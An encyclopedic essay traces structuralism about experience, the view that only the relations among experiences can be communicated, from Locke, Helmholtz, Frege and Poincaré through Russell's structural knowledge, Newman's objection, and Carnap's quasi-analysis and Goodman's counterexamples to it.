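# Structuralism about experience: the claim that only its relational structure can be communicated

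## The claim and its first versions, 1690–1905

Structuralism about experience is a family of philosophical views that start from the relations among our experiences. The best known is the claim that people can tell each other how their experiences are related, but never what any one of them is like in itself. For example, two people can agree that orange lies between red and yellow, and that pink is closer to red than to green, and they can check this by laying out paints. But if one asks what red is like, leaving aside everything it resembles, the other soon runs out of answers. Calling red "warm" is another comparison, and pointing at a tomato helps only somebody who already sees it, and who may see it differently.

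Philosophers call what the two agree on the *structure* of their colour experience. A structure is the pattern of relations among a set of items, described without saying what the items or the relations are in themselves. The two cannot convey the *content* of the experience, or its intrinsic quality, which is what it is like apart from its relations to other experiences. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red; the term leaves open whether they are intrinsic or relational. Something is *ineffable* if nobody can convey it in words or other public signs.

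### Four claims

The *communication claim* is that people can communicate only the structure of experience. Three similar claims are easy to confuse with it. The *knowledge claim* is that other people, including scientists, can know only the structure of somebody's experience. The *individuation claim* is that red is the quality it is because of its place among the colours. The *ontological claim*, the strongest, is that an experience has no content beyond its structure, so people who communicate that structure leave nothing out.

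The ontological claim does not follow from any of the others. Content might exist even if nobody could communicate it, just as a man who can no longer speak or move can still have toothache. Things can also exist that nobody can know about. For example, some exact number of birds flew over London at noon on a given day in 1690, but nobody will ever find out what it was. Deriving the ontological claim from either limit requires a further premise, such as that nothing exists unless somebody could communicate or check it, and this premise is at least as contentious as the conclusion.

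The individuation claim seems closer to the ontological claim but does not entail it. One could hold that an explosion's causes and effects make it the event it is, and still think that it had further properties, such as being hot. Similarly, red's place among the colours might determine which quality red is, so that any experience in that place must have that content, even though the content is something more than the place. The ontological claim does entail that only structure can be communicated or known, since it holds that experience contains nothing else.

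Researchers today draw part of this distinction under other names. In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink distinguish methodological structuralists, who think that scientific methods yield knowledge only of the structural features of consciousness, from ontic structuralists, who think that structure is all there is to consciousness. They add that someone could reject both views and still hold that a science of consciousness should investigate structure.

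### Isomorphism and symmetry

How much structure can determine by itself depends on the structure. For example, the tones C, C sharp and D lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line of pitch, counting in semitones. If the only relation is how far apart two tones are, the distances are 1, 1 and 2. Exchanging the two outer tones while leaving the middle one in place preserves every distance. A rearrangement that moves at least one item and preserves all the relations is a *symmetry* of the structure. Somebody who had only the list of distances could pick out the middle tone but could not tell the outer two apart.

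If the top tone is moved up to position 3, the distances become 1 (from 0 to 1), 2 (from 1 to 3) and 3 (from 0 to 3). Any rearrangement that preserves these distances must map the pair at distance 3 to itself, so the tone at 1 stays put. Swapping the other two would replace a distance of 1 with a distance of 2. The structure therefore has no symmetry, and the distances alone identify each tone. The tone at position 0, for example, is the only one with neighbours at distances 1 and 3.

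An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one matching of two sets in which items stand in a specified relation exactly when their partners do. Suppose that three shades of grey differ from one another by 1, 2 and 3 units of dissimilarity. They match tones at 0, 1 and 3 on a scale in only one way. Three evenly spaced greys would match tones at 0, 1 and 2 in two ways, one the reverse of the other. The number of matchings between two isomorphic structures is always one more than the number of symmetries each has, not counting the trivial symmetry that leaves every item in place.

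A unique matching between tones and greys pairs each tone with a grey, but greys have no sound, so knowing the matching isn't enough to know what the tones sound like. It only identifies each item's place in the structure. Whether the structure is symmetrical also depends on which relations are included. Reversing a series of evenly spaced tones preserves the distances between them, but it doesn't preserve the relation "higher than", because the highest tone moves to the bottom. Anyone who says that two people could have exchanged experiences without noticing therefore needs to say which relations the exchange has to preserve.

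### From Locke to Poincaré

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, II.xxxii.15), the English philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet produced in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and the reverse, because their organs differed. He wrote that nobody could ever know this, since one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there. It would also make no practical difference, because each man would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would tell the flowers apart equally well.

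Locke argued that simple ideas such as blue are never false, because they serve as marks by which we distinguish things. A mark that does this regularly is a good mark, whatever it looks like. He inferred from the privacy of ideas that a difference between people's ideas would go unknown and would cause no error in anyone's thought or speech. His example, in which two ideas have exchanged places, still assumes that there are ideas behind the words. He did not think that this exchange happens. He was inclined to believe that different people's ideas are "very near and undiscernibly alike", and said that he could offer many reasons for this, but did not. So his version of the knowledge claim rules out certainty but allows probable opinion. He traced the imagined difference to the organs, so anatomy might be relevant to it.

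The marks in Locke's story only have to differ from one another, and if sameness and difference are the only relations, any exchange preserves them and is therefore a symmetry. But colours have other relations too, such as one colour lying between two others. If only blue and yellow changed places for the man, he would see marigolds as other people see violets, but oranges as they do. If asked whether the colour of an orange lies between the colours of a poppy and a marigold, he would say no. Locke's exchange stays hidden only if it belongs to a rearrangement of all the colours that keeps every such relation. In modern arguments about the inverted spectrum, philosophers had to consider whether such a rearrangement exists.

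Whereas Locke compared one mind with another, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz compared sensations with their causes outside the body. In *The Facts of Perception*, an address he gave in Berlin in 1878, he asked how our ideas correspond to reality and answered that sensations are signs. A sign, unlike a picture, need not resemble what it stands for. The optic nerve produces sensations of light whether it is excited by light, pressure on the eyeball or an electric current, so the quality of the sensation depends a great deal on the nerve. But a system of signs must be regular, so that like causes in like circumstances produce like signs. We can then learn about an order among the causes from the order in which sensations follow one another, even though no sensation resembles its cause.

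Helmholtz changed his mind about how much we can learn from regularities among our sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick* describes an early, causal form of his theory, in which these regularities represent regularities among hidden external causes. In his later, more cautious form, we find lawful connections among our own movements and perceptions, and the belief in lasting things behind them is a hypothesis that goes beyond those laws.

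Both versions are about what perception can teach us about the world, and the argument doesn't depend on experience being private. To reach the claim about communication, one has to apply the same reasoning again, with words as the signs and another person's sensations as the things signified. Helmholtz's theory doesn't support the ontological claim either, because a sensation can work as a sign only if it differs from other sensations, and he took the differing qualities for granted. The physicist Max Planck later broadened the theory into the view that scientific knowledge is only of the relations between things, and his student Moritz Schlick went on to argue that nobody can express the content of experience.

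Locke had only asserted that an exchange would go unnoticed. The German logician Gottlob Frege found a case in which this can be proved, in section 26 of *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884). Frege's purpose there was to show that numbers are not ideas in anyone's head. He granted that we cannot compare one person's intuition of space with another's. ("Intuition" here is Kant's term for how space appears to us.) Yet everyone recognises the same axioms of geometry, even if only in practice, by finding their way around. Frege concluded that the part of space we can judge and put into words is objective, and that the purely intuitive part cannot be communicated.

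He then asked the reader to imagine two rational beings who intuit only projective properties, such as three points lying on one line or four points in one plane. Projective geometry ignores lengths and angles, and treats parallel lines and planes as meeting at infinity. What appears to one being as a point appears to the other as a plane, and vice versa. A line that joins two points for one being is a line where two planes intersect for the other. The two will never disagree about a theorem, because projective geometry has a principle of duality, by which swapping "point" and "plane" throughout any theorem produces another theorem. For example, two points determine a line, and so do two planes. Three points not on one line determine a plane, and three planes that do not share a line determine a point.

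Coordinates make the reason visible. Write a point as four numbers (x, y, z, w) and a plane as four numbers (a, b, c, d), where multiplying all four by the same non-zero factor changes nothing. The point lies in the plane exactly when

ax + by + cz + dw = 0,

and the equation reads the same whichever four numbers belong to the point. The exchange is a symmetry, then, with "the point lies in the plane" as the relation it preserves. Frege needed the restriction to projective properties for this. In ordinary Euclidean space two points always share a line and two parallel planes share none, so beings who noticed parallels would soon fall out over a theorem. Giving them that extra relation does to the geometry what moving the top tone from 2 to 3 did to the scale.

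Frege concluded that the word "point" means something objective to both beings, and that this meaning cannot be either being's intuition. He did not deny that they have intuitions, since the example requires two different ones. The example is also a problem for the individuation claim, because the two intuitions occupy matching places in the structure but are supposed to differ. A defender of that claim would have to reply that the beings do not differ, because there is nothing for the difference to consist in. Frege stipulated the difference and had no argument against this reply.

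In the same section, Frege says that to call snow white is to ascribe an objective property to it, which we recognise in daylight by a certain sensation. Under red light, a person may say that the snow looks red now but is white. A colour-blind person can talk about red and green without distinguishing them in sensation, because other people make the distinction or a physical test reveals it. Such a speaker shares the public meaning of the words but lacks even the relation between the two sensations that other speakers have. On Frege's account, then, speakers often communicate facts about surfaces rather than the structure of their experience, and they can share these facts even where that structure differs.

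The French mathematician Henri Poincaré stated the communication claim outright in *The Value of Science* (1905). He wrote that other people's sensations are for us "a world eternally closed". In his example, a cherry and a poppy give one man sensation A and his neighbour sensation B, while a leaf gives the first man B and the neighbour A. Both men call the cherry red and the leaf green, so neither will ever learn of the difference. But each can establish that the cherry and the poppy produce the *same* sensation in the other, since the other gives them the same name. Poincaré concluded that people can communicate the relations between their sensations but not the sensations' pure quality.

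Poincaré based his account of science on this claim. He argued that what is objective must be common to many minds, that only discourse can make it common, and that discourse can convey only relations. He concluded that only relations have objective value. He thought the history of physics supported him. Fresnel explained light as a motion in the ether and Maxwell explained it by electric currents, yet the relations Fresnel had found among his hypothetical motions also held among Maxwell's hypothetical currents. Poincaré therefore thought sceptics were wrong to treat it as a failing that science teaches us only relations.

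Poincaré's inference from shared names to shared relations is weaker than he made it look. Frege's colour-blind speaker uses "red" and "green" as others do, so anyone judging by his words alone would wrongly conclude that he experiences the difference between them. Detecting the error takes a better test, such as asking him to sort unfamiliar samples that differ only in hue.

Comparing tastes doesn't settle whether two people have the same sensations either. Frege had said that his two beings might differ in what they found beautiful, and that this would not be a sure sign that their intuitions differed. Poincaré considered the opposite case, in which John and James are moved by the same things. He suggested that the emotion might accompany sensation A in John and sensation B in James. He thought it more likely that the emotion comes from the harmony of the relations and does not depend on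 the qualities of the sensations.

Near the end of the argument, Poincaré wrote that "the sole objective reality consists in the relations of things", which reads like the ontological claim only out of context. In a footnote that rules out this reading for experience, he explained that he was using "real" to mean "objective", perhaps wrongly, since our dreams are real without being objective. He also required an objective order to correspond to sensations that somebody has actually had, and regarded a well-ordered system without this correspondence as mere fiction. The incommunicable qualities therefore remain in his account as the things that the relations connect.

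He did not ask whether the relations are any more public than the qualities. If James has no access to John's sensations, he also has no access to what John feels when John finds two of them alike. James learns only that John groups the cherry with the poppy and puts the leaf in a different group.

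## Russell's structural knowledge and Newman's objection, 1912–1928

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell held that each of us knows the qualities of his own experiences directly but knows only the structure of the physical world outside us. For Russell, then, the inaccessible qualities belong to matter, whereas for Poincaré they belong to other people's experiences. Russell's claim is about our knowledge of things like tables, light and electrons, so one can accept it without accepting any of the four claims about experience.

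### Acquaintance and description

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell used *acquaintance* to mean being directly aware of a thing, without having to infer it from anything else. Someone who sees and touches a table is acquainted with what Russell then called sense-data, such as a brown colour and a feeling of hardness, but not with the table itself. He knows the table by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data, much as one might know of the tallest man in Norway without having met him.

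Russell used the example of light to explain what we can know about physical objects. Physicists describe light as a wave motion, and a blind man can understand this description because he can feel waves on a sea voyage. But he cannot learn from it what sighted people mean by "light", which is something they see. Russell thought we are all in a similar position with physical objects. If one object looks blue and another looks red, we may presume some corresponding difference between them, but we are not acquainted with whatever makes them look that way.

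In chapter 6 of *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919), Russell defined two relations as having the same structure if there is an isomorphism between the things they relate. The Cambridge mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, illustrated the definition with four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle, each joined by a line to its neighbours, have the same structure, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

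In the same chapter, Russell discussed philosophers who held that appearances are subjective and that the things in themselves behind them differ from one another in corresponding ways. They usually added that we can know very little about those things. Russell replied that if the differences did correspond, the world of appearances and the world of things in themselves would have the same structure, so any proposition we can communicate would be true of both or of neither. Any remaining difference could not be put into words, and science could ignore it.

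This extends the communication claim to every subject. It is hard to reconcile with what Russell had said in 1912. If "blue" names a quality the speaker is acquainted with, then "this is blue" is true of the sense-datum but not of its cause. To keep the general claim, Russell would have needed to show that no hearer can grasp what the speaker means by "blue".

### From percepts to their causes

By 1927, Russell spoke of *percepts* instead of sense-data. *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science* explains that he had stopped distinguishing the act of sensing from the thing sensed. He now regarded seeing a patch of colour and the patch itself as one event, so he needed only one word for them.

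In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) set out how we can learn from percepts about events that nobody perceives. He assumed that each percept has a cause outside the sense organ, its *stimulus*. He thought this could not be proved, but accepted it as scientists accept other hypotheses, because it makes the laws simpler and more continuous. He also assumed that different percepts have different stimuli, which follows from the maxim "same cause, same effect". On these assumptions, if somebody hears three notes, each higher than the last, the notes have three different stimuli, because stimuli alike in every respect would have produced notes that sounded alike.

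Russell next assumed that different stimuli produce different percepts, at least roughly. This gives a one-to-one matching between notes and stimuli, which he used to carry the order of the notes over to their causes. He concluded that the stimuli also form a series "in respect of some character which corresponds causally with pitch". We know that there is such a series, but not what the character is like in itself.

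The matching is rough because two things that look alike to the naked eye may look different under a microscope, in which case the stimuli have structure that the first percepts lacked. Russell's principle also implies that the three stimuli differ, but three things can differ without forming a series. To get the series, Russell appealed to the continuity of events in space and time, and he presented this step as an assumption ("we may assume").

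A physicist who reasons in this way may use the difference between blue and red, but not what Russell called "the blueness of blue". Like Locke, Russell thought that if two people's colours were exchanged, nobody would discover it and it would do no harm. His example was red and green. But if one person sees two colours where another sees only one, a test can reveal the difference, as it could with Frege's colour-blind speaker.

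Russell concluded that a person is most certain of his own percepts, less certain of the percepts of other people who can communicate with him, and least certain of events that nobody perceives. He said that we know much about the structure of these unperceived events and nothing about their quality.

Russell argued that percepts are events in the brain, because physicists locate events by their causal connections and percepts are causally close to events in the nerves. When a physiologist looks at a patient's brain, his percepts are part of his own brain, and he can infer from them only the structure of the patient's. By attending to his own percepts, he gains some knowledge of his own brain that is not merely formal. On this view, experience is the only part of the physical world whose quality anybody knows, whereas people usually think of experience as hidden and the brain as open to inspection.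 Russell therefore rejected the ontological claim about experience, and rejected the knowledge claim at least for a person's knowledge of himself.

### The blind man who knows all of physics

In 1927 Russell returned to his 1912 example of a blind man, this time writing that such a man can know the whole of physics. He argued that a man who can see still knows things that the blind man does not, so this further knowledge is no part of physics.

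According to Russell, the blind man lacks acquaintance with the qualities of colour. He can still learn their structure, because somebody can teach him that orange lies between red and yellow, along with every other such comparison. An ideal physicist could predict that a certain stimulus will reach somebody's eye, and could trace the events that follow in the eye and the brain. One of those events is a visual percept, but the physicist could not learn from physics alone that it is one, and the blind man has only physics to rely on.

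Russell treated all this as obvious, and it does seem hard to deny that the blind man is missing something, but it is less clear that what he is missing is non-structural. If physicists do not describe all the relations among colour experiences, a man who knew only physics might be missing some of those relations. To conclude that the missing knowledge is not structural, Russell also needs the premise that the man could learn every relation among colour experiences and still not know what red looks like. Russell would surely have accepted this premise, but the example does not establish it.

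Russell thought that two percepts could have the same structure but differ in quality. If so, someone who knew all the physical laws could not work out which of the two a given stimulus would produce. They would also need what Russell called a "dictionary", which pairs physical events in the head with their qualities, and psychologists would have to compile it by studying percepts. Russell thought such a dictionary was probably possible, since we roughly infer other people's percepts from the stimuli. For example, when someone reads the lesson in church, the congregation can follow the words in their own Bibles.

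But, as with Poincaré's cherry and poppy, the congregation would follow just as well if each member had different visual qualities. A person can fill in the qualities only from his own case, and must then assume that they are the same for everybody. If they are, red and green are never exchanged between people with similar brains. Russell remarked that nobody could discover such an exchange, which suggests that we could not confirm the assumption.

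### Newman's theorem

Max Newman heard Russell give some of these chapters as lectures in Cambridge in 1926 and helped him with two chapters of the book, according to Grattan-Guinness's *Logic, Topology and Physics* (2012). Newman objected in the journal *Mind* in April 1928 that if we know only the structure of the external world, we know almost nothing about it.

He took Russell to be saying that there is some relation R that gives the world a certain structure W, and that we know nothing about R except that it exists. To see what is wrong with this, take a cup, a key and a coin. A relation puts them in a strict order if, of any two, exactly one comes before the other, and if whatever comes before a second thing also comes before everything after it. Logicians commonly treat a relation as the set of ordered pairs that stand in it, so the set

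{(cup, key), (cup, coin), (key, coin)}

is a relation that puts the cup first, the key second and the coin third. There are three choices for first place, two for second and one for third, which makes six such relations. The same six exist for any three objects, whatever they are like. Somebody who says only that some relation puts certain objects in a strict order with three places has therefore told us that there are three of them, and nothing else.

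Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* gives the general theorem in its modern form. Let W be a structure consisting of a set D and a relation R among its members, and let C be any collection with as many members as D. Then there is a relation on C with the same structure as W.

The proof takes two steps. Since C and D have equally many members, there is a one-to-one matching f of D with C. Now define a relation S on C by the rule that

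f(x) bears S to f(y) exactly when x bears R to y.

This rule makes f preserve the relation in both directions, so f is an isomorphism. The proof doesn't depend on what the members of C are.

Different matchings may produce the same relation. Newman's four people can be matched with the four dots in 24 ways, but the circle has eight symmetries, counting the trivial one, so eight matchings produce each relation. Four people can therefore have the structure of the circle in three ways. The three objects in a row have only the trivial symmetry, so all six matchings produce different relations.

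A statement that names the relation can be false. "The key is heavier than the cup, and the cup is heavier than the coin" is false of many keys, cups and coins. Newman accepted that statements about structure can be important when they concern a definite relation, but he thought Russell had left himself without one. Russell called the relation that orders events "causal continuity", but the name adds nothing if we know nothing about what it stands for. The series of stimuli has the same problem. If "some character" can be any character, the theorem guarantees the series whenever there are at least three stimuli.

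### Russell's letter

Russell replied to Newman on 24 April 1928, in a letter that Grattan-Guinness reprints. He wrote that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He now realized he had never meant that we know only structure. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, and in particular that a percept and an unperceived event can be co-punctual. Five events are *co-punctual* if some region is common to all of them. He believed we can perceive this relation among percepts. He had not yet worked out how far this assumption would answer Newman's objection, or how much it would weaken the rest of his theory.

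Most readers have taken Russell's letter as conceding Newman's objection. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disagrees, partly because he thinks Russell left out a word. Russell remarked in passing that a statement about the number of events is not quite trivial if the number is finite, and Landini thinks he meant "not finite". A finite collection can be well-ordered in only one pattern, whereas an infinite collection can be well-ordered in many, so only in the infinite case would its structure involve more than its number.

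This is ingenious but unconvincing. Landini reports that the typescript, which Russell corrected by hand, has no sign of the word. The sentence also makes good sense as it stands, because a theory that fixed the exact number of events in the universe would be rather impressive. Nor would an infinite number of events answer Newman's objection. The whole numbers can be put in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, or in an order where 0 comes after all the others. These orders have different structures, but both exist on the same numbers, so if we are told only that some relation of either kind exists, we still learn nothing about the numbers except how many there are.

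Landini's other argument is better. He points out that Russell admitted that we know of a correlation between percepts and their causes, which is different from knowing what the causes are like or how they are related to one another. On this reading, Russell gave up very little. But the correlation covers only events that cause percepts. Newman's example was the formation of the solar system, which nobody witnessed. Describing how those events were related requires a relation that holds among unperceived events.

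Russell seems to have eventually accepted this in *Human Knowledge* (1948). According to Grattan-Guinness, he said, without mentioning Newman, that the relation that orders events in space-time must come from experience, since otherwise claims about its geometry would have no substantial empirical content. For this relation he suggested contiguity or *compresence*, which holds between two simultaneous parts of one experience.

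### What the repairs add

If we are acquainted with such a relation, Newman's theorem doesn't undermine our claims, because it guarantees only that some relation has the right structure, and we would be talking about compresence in particular. Newman thought that Russell needed a repair of this kind, with "causal proximity" as the directly known relation, but he saw difficulties with it. We know proximity from pairs of percepts, and we would have to extend the concept to events inside atoms. Newman added that once we allow direct knowledge of one non-structural fact about unperceived events, it is hard to say why there should not be more.

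Russell could answer the first worry better than most. He held that percepts are physical events, so a person who is aware of two percepts together is already acquainted with a relation that holds in the physical world. Russell still has to infer that the same relation holds elsewhere. That inference may be shaky, but its conclusion isn't trivial. However, the inference conflicts with his 1927 statement that we can infer only the mathematical properties of physical space.

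Newman also offered the relation of succession in time. In his answer to Russell's letter, he said that he directly understood what it is for unperceived things to happen one after another, but had no such understanding of distance between them. More recently, the philosopher Holger Lyre has revived the appeal to spatial and temporal relations. Kleiner reports Lyre's argument that we are directly acquainted with some of these relations because our sense organs encode them. It is doubtful that encoding is enough for direct acquaintance, since a nerve could encode a relation among outside events using a quite different relation among its own signals. Every version reintroduces non-structural knowledge, in the form of knowledge of what a relation is.

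Others have tried to rule out contrived relations, so that "there is some relation" means "there is some *natural* relation". Newman anticipated this and considered excluding "fictitious" relations, which have no property except that they hold between the things they hold between. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that joins a to each of the others but joins no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and though trivial, it is not fictitious in this sense. So the defender has to say that only important relations count, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. The alternative was to make importance a basic and unanalysable feature of the world, which he called absurd.

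That last step needs more argument, because many philosophers now accept that some relations are more natural than others, as Rudolf Carnap did in 1928 when he faced a similar difficulty. In a related dispute, Hilary Putnam used a result in logic to show that an ideal theory can always be matched to the world if the world has enough objects. G. H. Merrill replied that not every set of pairs is the extension of a physical relation. Putnam answered that which relations count as physical depends on which predicates our theory adopts. Landini, who describes this exchange, calls the result a stalemate.

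Even if we grant Merrill his physical relations, they may rule out less than he needs. The key may be heaviest, the coin oldest and the cup furthest north, so natural relations may put the three objects in several of the six orders. Newman argued more generally that anyone who relies on important relations must also show that they do not produce every possible structure. This worry is serious for three objects in a row but less so for something as intricate as the structure of space-time, where it would be surprising if every pattern one could name were produced by some natural relation. But the defender now claims to know that a relation is natural, which is a fact about the relation itself and not just about which things stand in it.

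The remaining repair uses an idea of Frank Ramsey, whom Russell thanked alongside Newman in the preface to *The Analysis of Matter*. The *Ramsey sentence* of a theory keeps the words for observable things and replaces each theoretical term with "there is some property" or "there is some relation". *Structural realists*, who think that science gives us knowledge of the structure of the unobservable world, have used Ramsey sentences to state that knowledge. Suppose a theory says that one note is higher than another exactly when its cause vibrates faster. Its Ramsey sentence says that there is some relation that the cause of one note bears to the cause of another exactly when the first note is higher. If the three notes have three different causes, such a relation exists, because we can define one by pairing the cause of each note with the cause of every lower note. The Ramsey sentence therefore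 tells us that the causes are distinct, but nothing about how they vibrate.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman generalized Newman's objection in 1985. If everything a theory implies about observable things is true, and the world contains the right number of objects, then the theory's Ramsey sentence is true. The Ramsey sentence still has content, since it implies all of the original theory's predictions about observable things. But a realist wants to claim more than that these predictions are true, and to do so has to appeal to a known relation or a natural one.

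A Ramsey sentence gets whatever content it has from the words it keeps, such as "higher" applied to musical notes. For Russell, we understand those words because we are acquainted with the notes and with the relation between them. Someone who held that we know experience, too, only by its structure could not appeal to this acquaintance, and Kleiner is among those who have raised Newman's objection against that view.

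## Carnap's structural descriptions of experience, 1928–1951

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1928), in *The Logical Structure of the World*, went further than Russell. He held that scientists could in principle replace all their statements, including those about experience, with statements about structure alone. Philosophers usually call the book the *Aufbau*, from its German title.

Carnap distinguished describing relations from describing structure. "Anna is Ben's mother" describes a relation because it names the relation between them. A description of structure leaves out which relation it is, like a diagram of dots and arrows without a key.

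### Why science should keep to structure

Each of us starts from their own stream of experience, but a scientific statement should hold for everybody. Carnap thought that the material of different people's streams could not be compared, and in section 66 he called it "absurd" to compare two people's sensations in their immediately given quality. But he also thought that all streams share certain structural properties, so science can be objective if it restricts itself to these.

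Locke had assumed that a violet either does or doesn't look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, although nobody can find out which. Carnap called the comparison absurd, which suggests that there is nothing to find out. He gave no argument for this in section 66, though he later attacked talk of unutterable content more directly. He didn't deny that experience has a material side, but he called it subjective and left it out of science. This commits him to the communication claim and the knowledge claim about science, but not to the ontological claim.

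Carnap cited Poincaré's view that only the relations between sensations are objective, and called it a step in the right direction. He said it did not go far enough, because relations also have qualities that we cannot communicate, a difficulty Poincaré had passed over. Carnap concluded that we have to go on from relations to their structure, and credited Russell's 1919 book with showing why this matters.

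What structure people share is less obvious. Two people have different experiences in a different order, so their whole streams of experience are surely not isomorphic. They can at best share something more general, such as the number of dimensions in which colours vary.

### The railway map

If scientists may describe only structure, they need some way to pick out particular things without pointing at them or naming them. Carnap used a map of the railways of Europe and Asia to explain how this could work. The map distorts all the distances and has no names, so it shows only which stations have a line between them. The task is to work out which dot stands for which station, and we may consult a second map that has the names.

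Carnap suggested starting with the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose eight lines meet at each of twenty junctions. For each junction, we count the stations along each line before the next junction, and we are unlikely to find two junctions with the same eight numbers. If two do match, we compare their neighbouring junctions, then the neighbours of those, and so on. Once we can name one dot, we can soon name the others.

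In a network of seven stations, for example, three branch lines meet at a junction and have one, two and three further stations on them. The junction is the only station with three neighbours. No two of the other stations have both the same distance from the junction and the same branch length, so the pattern of connections identifies all seven. Carnap called this kind of identification a *structural definite description*.

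If the longest branch loses its last station, two branches have two stations each, and exchanging them preserves every connection. Because of this symmetry, we can no longer tell from the map which of these branches is which. Carnap proposed adding more relations. A road from the end of one of the equal branches to the station on the short branch would distinguish them. To keep the description structural, we would have to add the road as a second diagram, without saying that it represents roads. Carnap was willing to go on adding relations of trade, climate and history until no science had any left. If two places still matched, he said, they would be indistinguishable for science. Someone in one of the places could not distinguish them by saying that he is there and not in the other, because a man just like him in the other place would say the same.

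Carnap's method resembles the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of "point" and "line" as whatever satisfies the axioms of geometry. Neuber explains in *Carnap's Aufbau and the Early Schlick* that Carnap thought axioms define only a class of objects, whereas a structural description picks out an individual. Such a description can therefore fail for empirical reasons, if no object in the world fits it or if more than one does.

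The method also depends on knowing which relation to look for. By Newman's theorem, without a key to identify the relation, the diagram of the seven stations fits seven spoons equally well. Carnap assumed that somebody who inspects the geography can tell whether a diagram represents the roads or the telephone lines. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the person already knowing what a road is.

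### Quasi-analysis

When Carnap applied this method to experience, he took as his basic items *elementary experiences*, each of which is everything a person is conscious of at one moment, including sights, sounds and feelings. Partly because of the Gestalt psychologists, he thought we experience the whole first and distinguish its parts only by comparing it with other wholes. His example was the chord C-E-G. Someone who had never heard a chord before would hardly think it had three parts. Carnap thought we hear the C in it because we have noticed how it resembles other chords with a C.

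But if elementary experiences have no parts, it is hard to see how anyone could define red, which we would normally call a part of some of them. Carnap's solution was *quasi-analysis*. It starts from a list of the pairs of experiences that are similar, in the sense of having at least one quality in common, but the list doesn't say which quality. We then look for every group of experiences that meets two conditions:

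1. Any two members of the group are similar.
2. No experience outside the group is similar to all its members.

Carnap called these groups *similarity circles* and let each of them stand for a quality.

Suppose that experience 1 is of red, experience 2 of red and green, and experience 3 of green. The similar pairs are 1–2 and 2–3. Experiences 1 and 2 form a group, because they are similar and experience 3 is not similar to 1. Experiences 2 and 3 form another for the same reason. All three together break the first condition, and experience 2 alone breaks the second. There are therefore two qualities, and experience 2 has both.

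We still do not know which of the two groups is red. Swapping experiences 1 and 3 leaves the list unchanged, so the structure has a symmetry, and Carnap accepted that we can give the groups only arbitrary names. We would need more experiences or more relations to tell them apart, as in the railway example.

When Carnap replaced statements about red with statements about a group of experiences, he required only that the new statements be true in the same cases as the old ones, not that they have the same meaning. So quasi-analysis doesn't commit him to saying that red is nothing but a group of similar experiences.

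### Goodman's counterexamples

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave two cases in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) where quasi-analysis goes wrong. In the first, green occurs only in experiences that also contain red. In the second, any two of three experiences share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. The table compares these cases with the successful case and with three experiences of plain red.

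| Experience 1 | Experience 2 | Experience 3 | Similar pairs | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red, green | green | 1–2, 2–3 | {1, 2} and {2, 3} |
| red | red, green | red, green | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| red, green | green, blue | red, blue | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| red | red | red | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | {1, 2, 3} |

In the second row, experiences 2 and 3 should form a group for green, but experience 1 is similar to both of them, so this group breaks the second condition and quasi-analysis misses green. In the third row, quasi-analysis replaces three colours with a single quality that matches none of them. The last three rows have the same list of pairs, so no procedure could distinguish between them using only that list.

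Carnap had noticed the first problem himself, and something close to the second. He replied that such cases are unlikely if there are many items, each has few qualities and the qualities occur independently. This reply might work for coloured objects, his example, but an elementary experience includes the whole visual field and everything the person hears and feels. If somebody has a constant ringing in his ears, any two of his experiences share the ringing, so all of them are similar and, according to quasi-analysis, he has only ever experienced one quality.

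Richer relations would help. If we know how many qualities each pair shares, we can tell the second row from the fourth, because experiences 2 and 3 share two colours in the second row and only one in the fourth. We still can't tell the third row from the fourth, because every pair shares one colour in both. For that we need to know whether all three experiences have a quality in common. But the same problem then arises with four experiences that each lack a different one of four colours, since any three of them share a colour but all four do not. Counting shared qualities also treats experiences as if they had parts, which Carnap had wanted to avoid.

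Goodman instead changed the basic items to qualities, which he ordered by similarity. Carnap favored a similar approach in his 1961 preface, where he preferred to begin with items such as a certain red at a certain place in the visual field at a certain time, and to use several relations. Goodman's cases therefore count against one very sparse structure, not against structural descriptions in general.

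### Identifying the sense of sight

In his own system Carnap used a looser relation, which holds between two experiences if they contain qualities that are alike but not necessarily the same. If many experiences each contain one shade of grey from a series of four, and neighbouring shades count as alike, the similarity circles are the experiences of shades 1 and 2, those of shades 2 and 3, and those of shades 3 and 4. These circles overlap, and Carnap took the qualities to be the largest pieces that the overlaps leave undivided. For example, only the experiences of shade 2 are in both the first and second circles, so they form one such piece. This method recovers all four shades and their order, but not which end is dark.

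Carnap then sorted the qualities into senses by whether a series of small steps connects them. Such a series connects any two colours, but not a colour and a sound. He identified sight by its number of dimensions, as we recognise a junction by its number of lines. Sight, he held, is the only sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness.

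Goodman also found a mistake in Carnap's use of dimension to distinguish sight from the other senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the standard definition of dimension gives every finite collection the dimension 0. Carnap assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences, so sight has the same dimension as all the other senses. Hannes Leitgeb has since avoided the problem with a different definition and different basic items.

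The repaired description would not capture what seeing is like, and it would fit both of two people whose colours were swapped if the swap preserved all the similarities. It would not fit someone whose colours varied in only two dimensions, because that person's sight would have four dimensions in all rather than the usual five. Carnap wrote in 1961 that he had meant people with normal senses who are not colour-blind.

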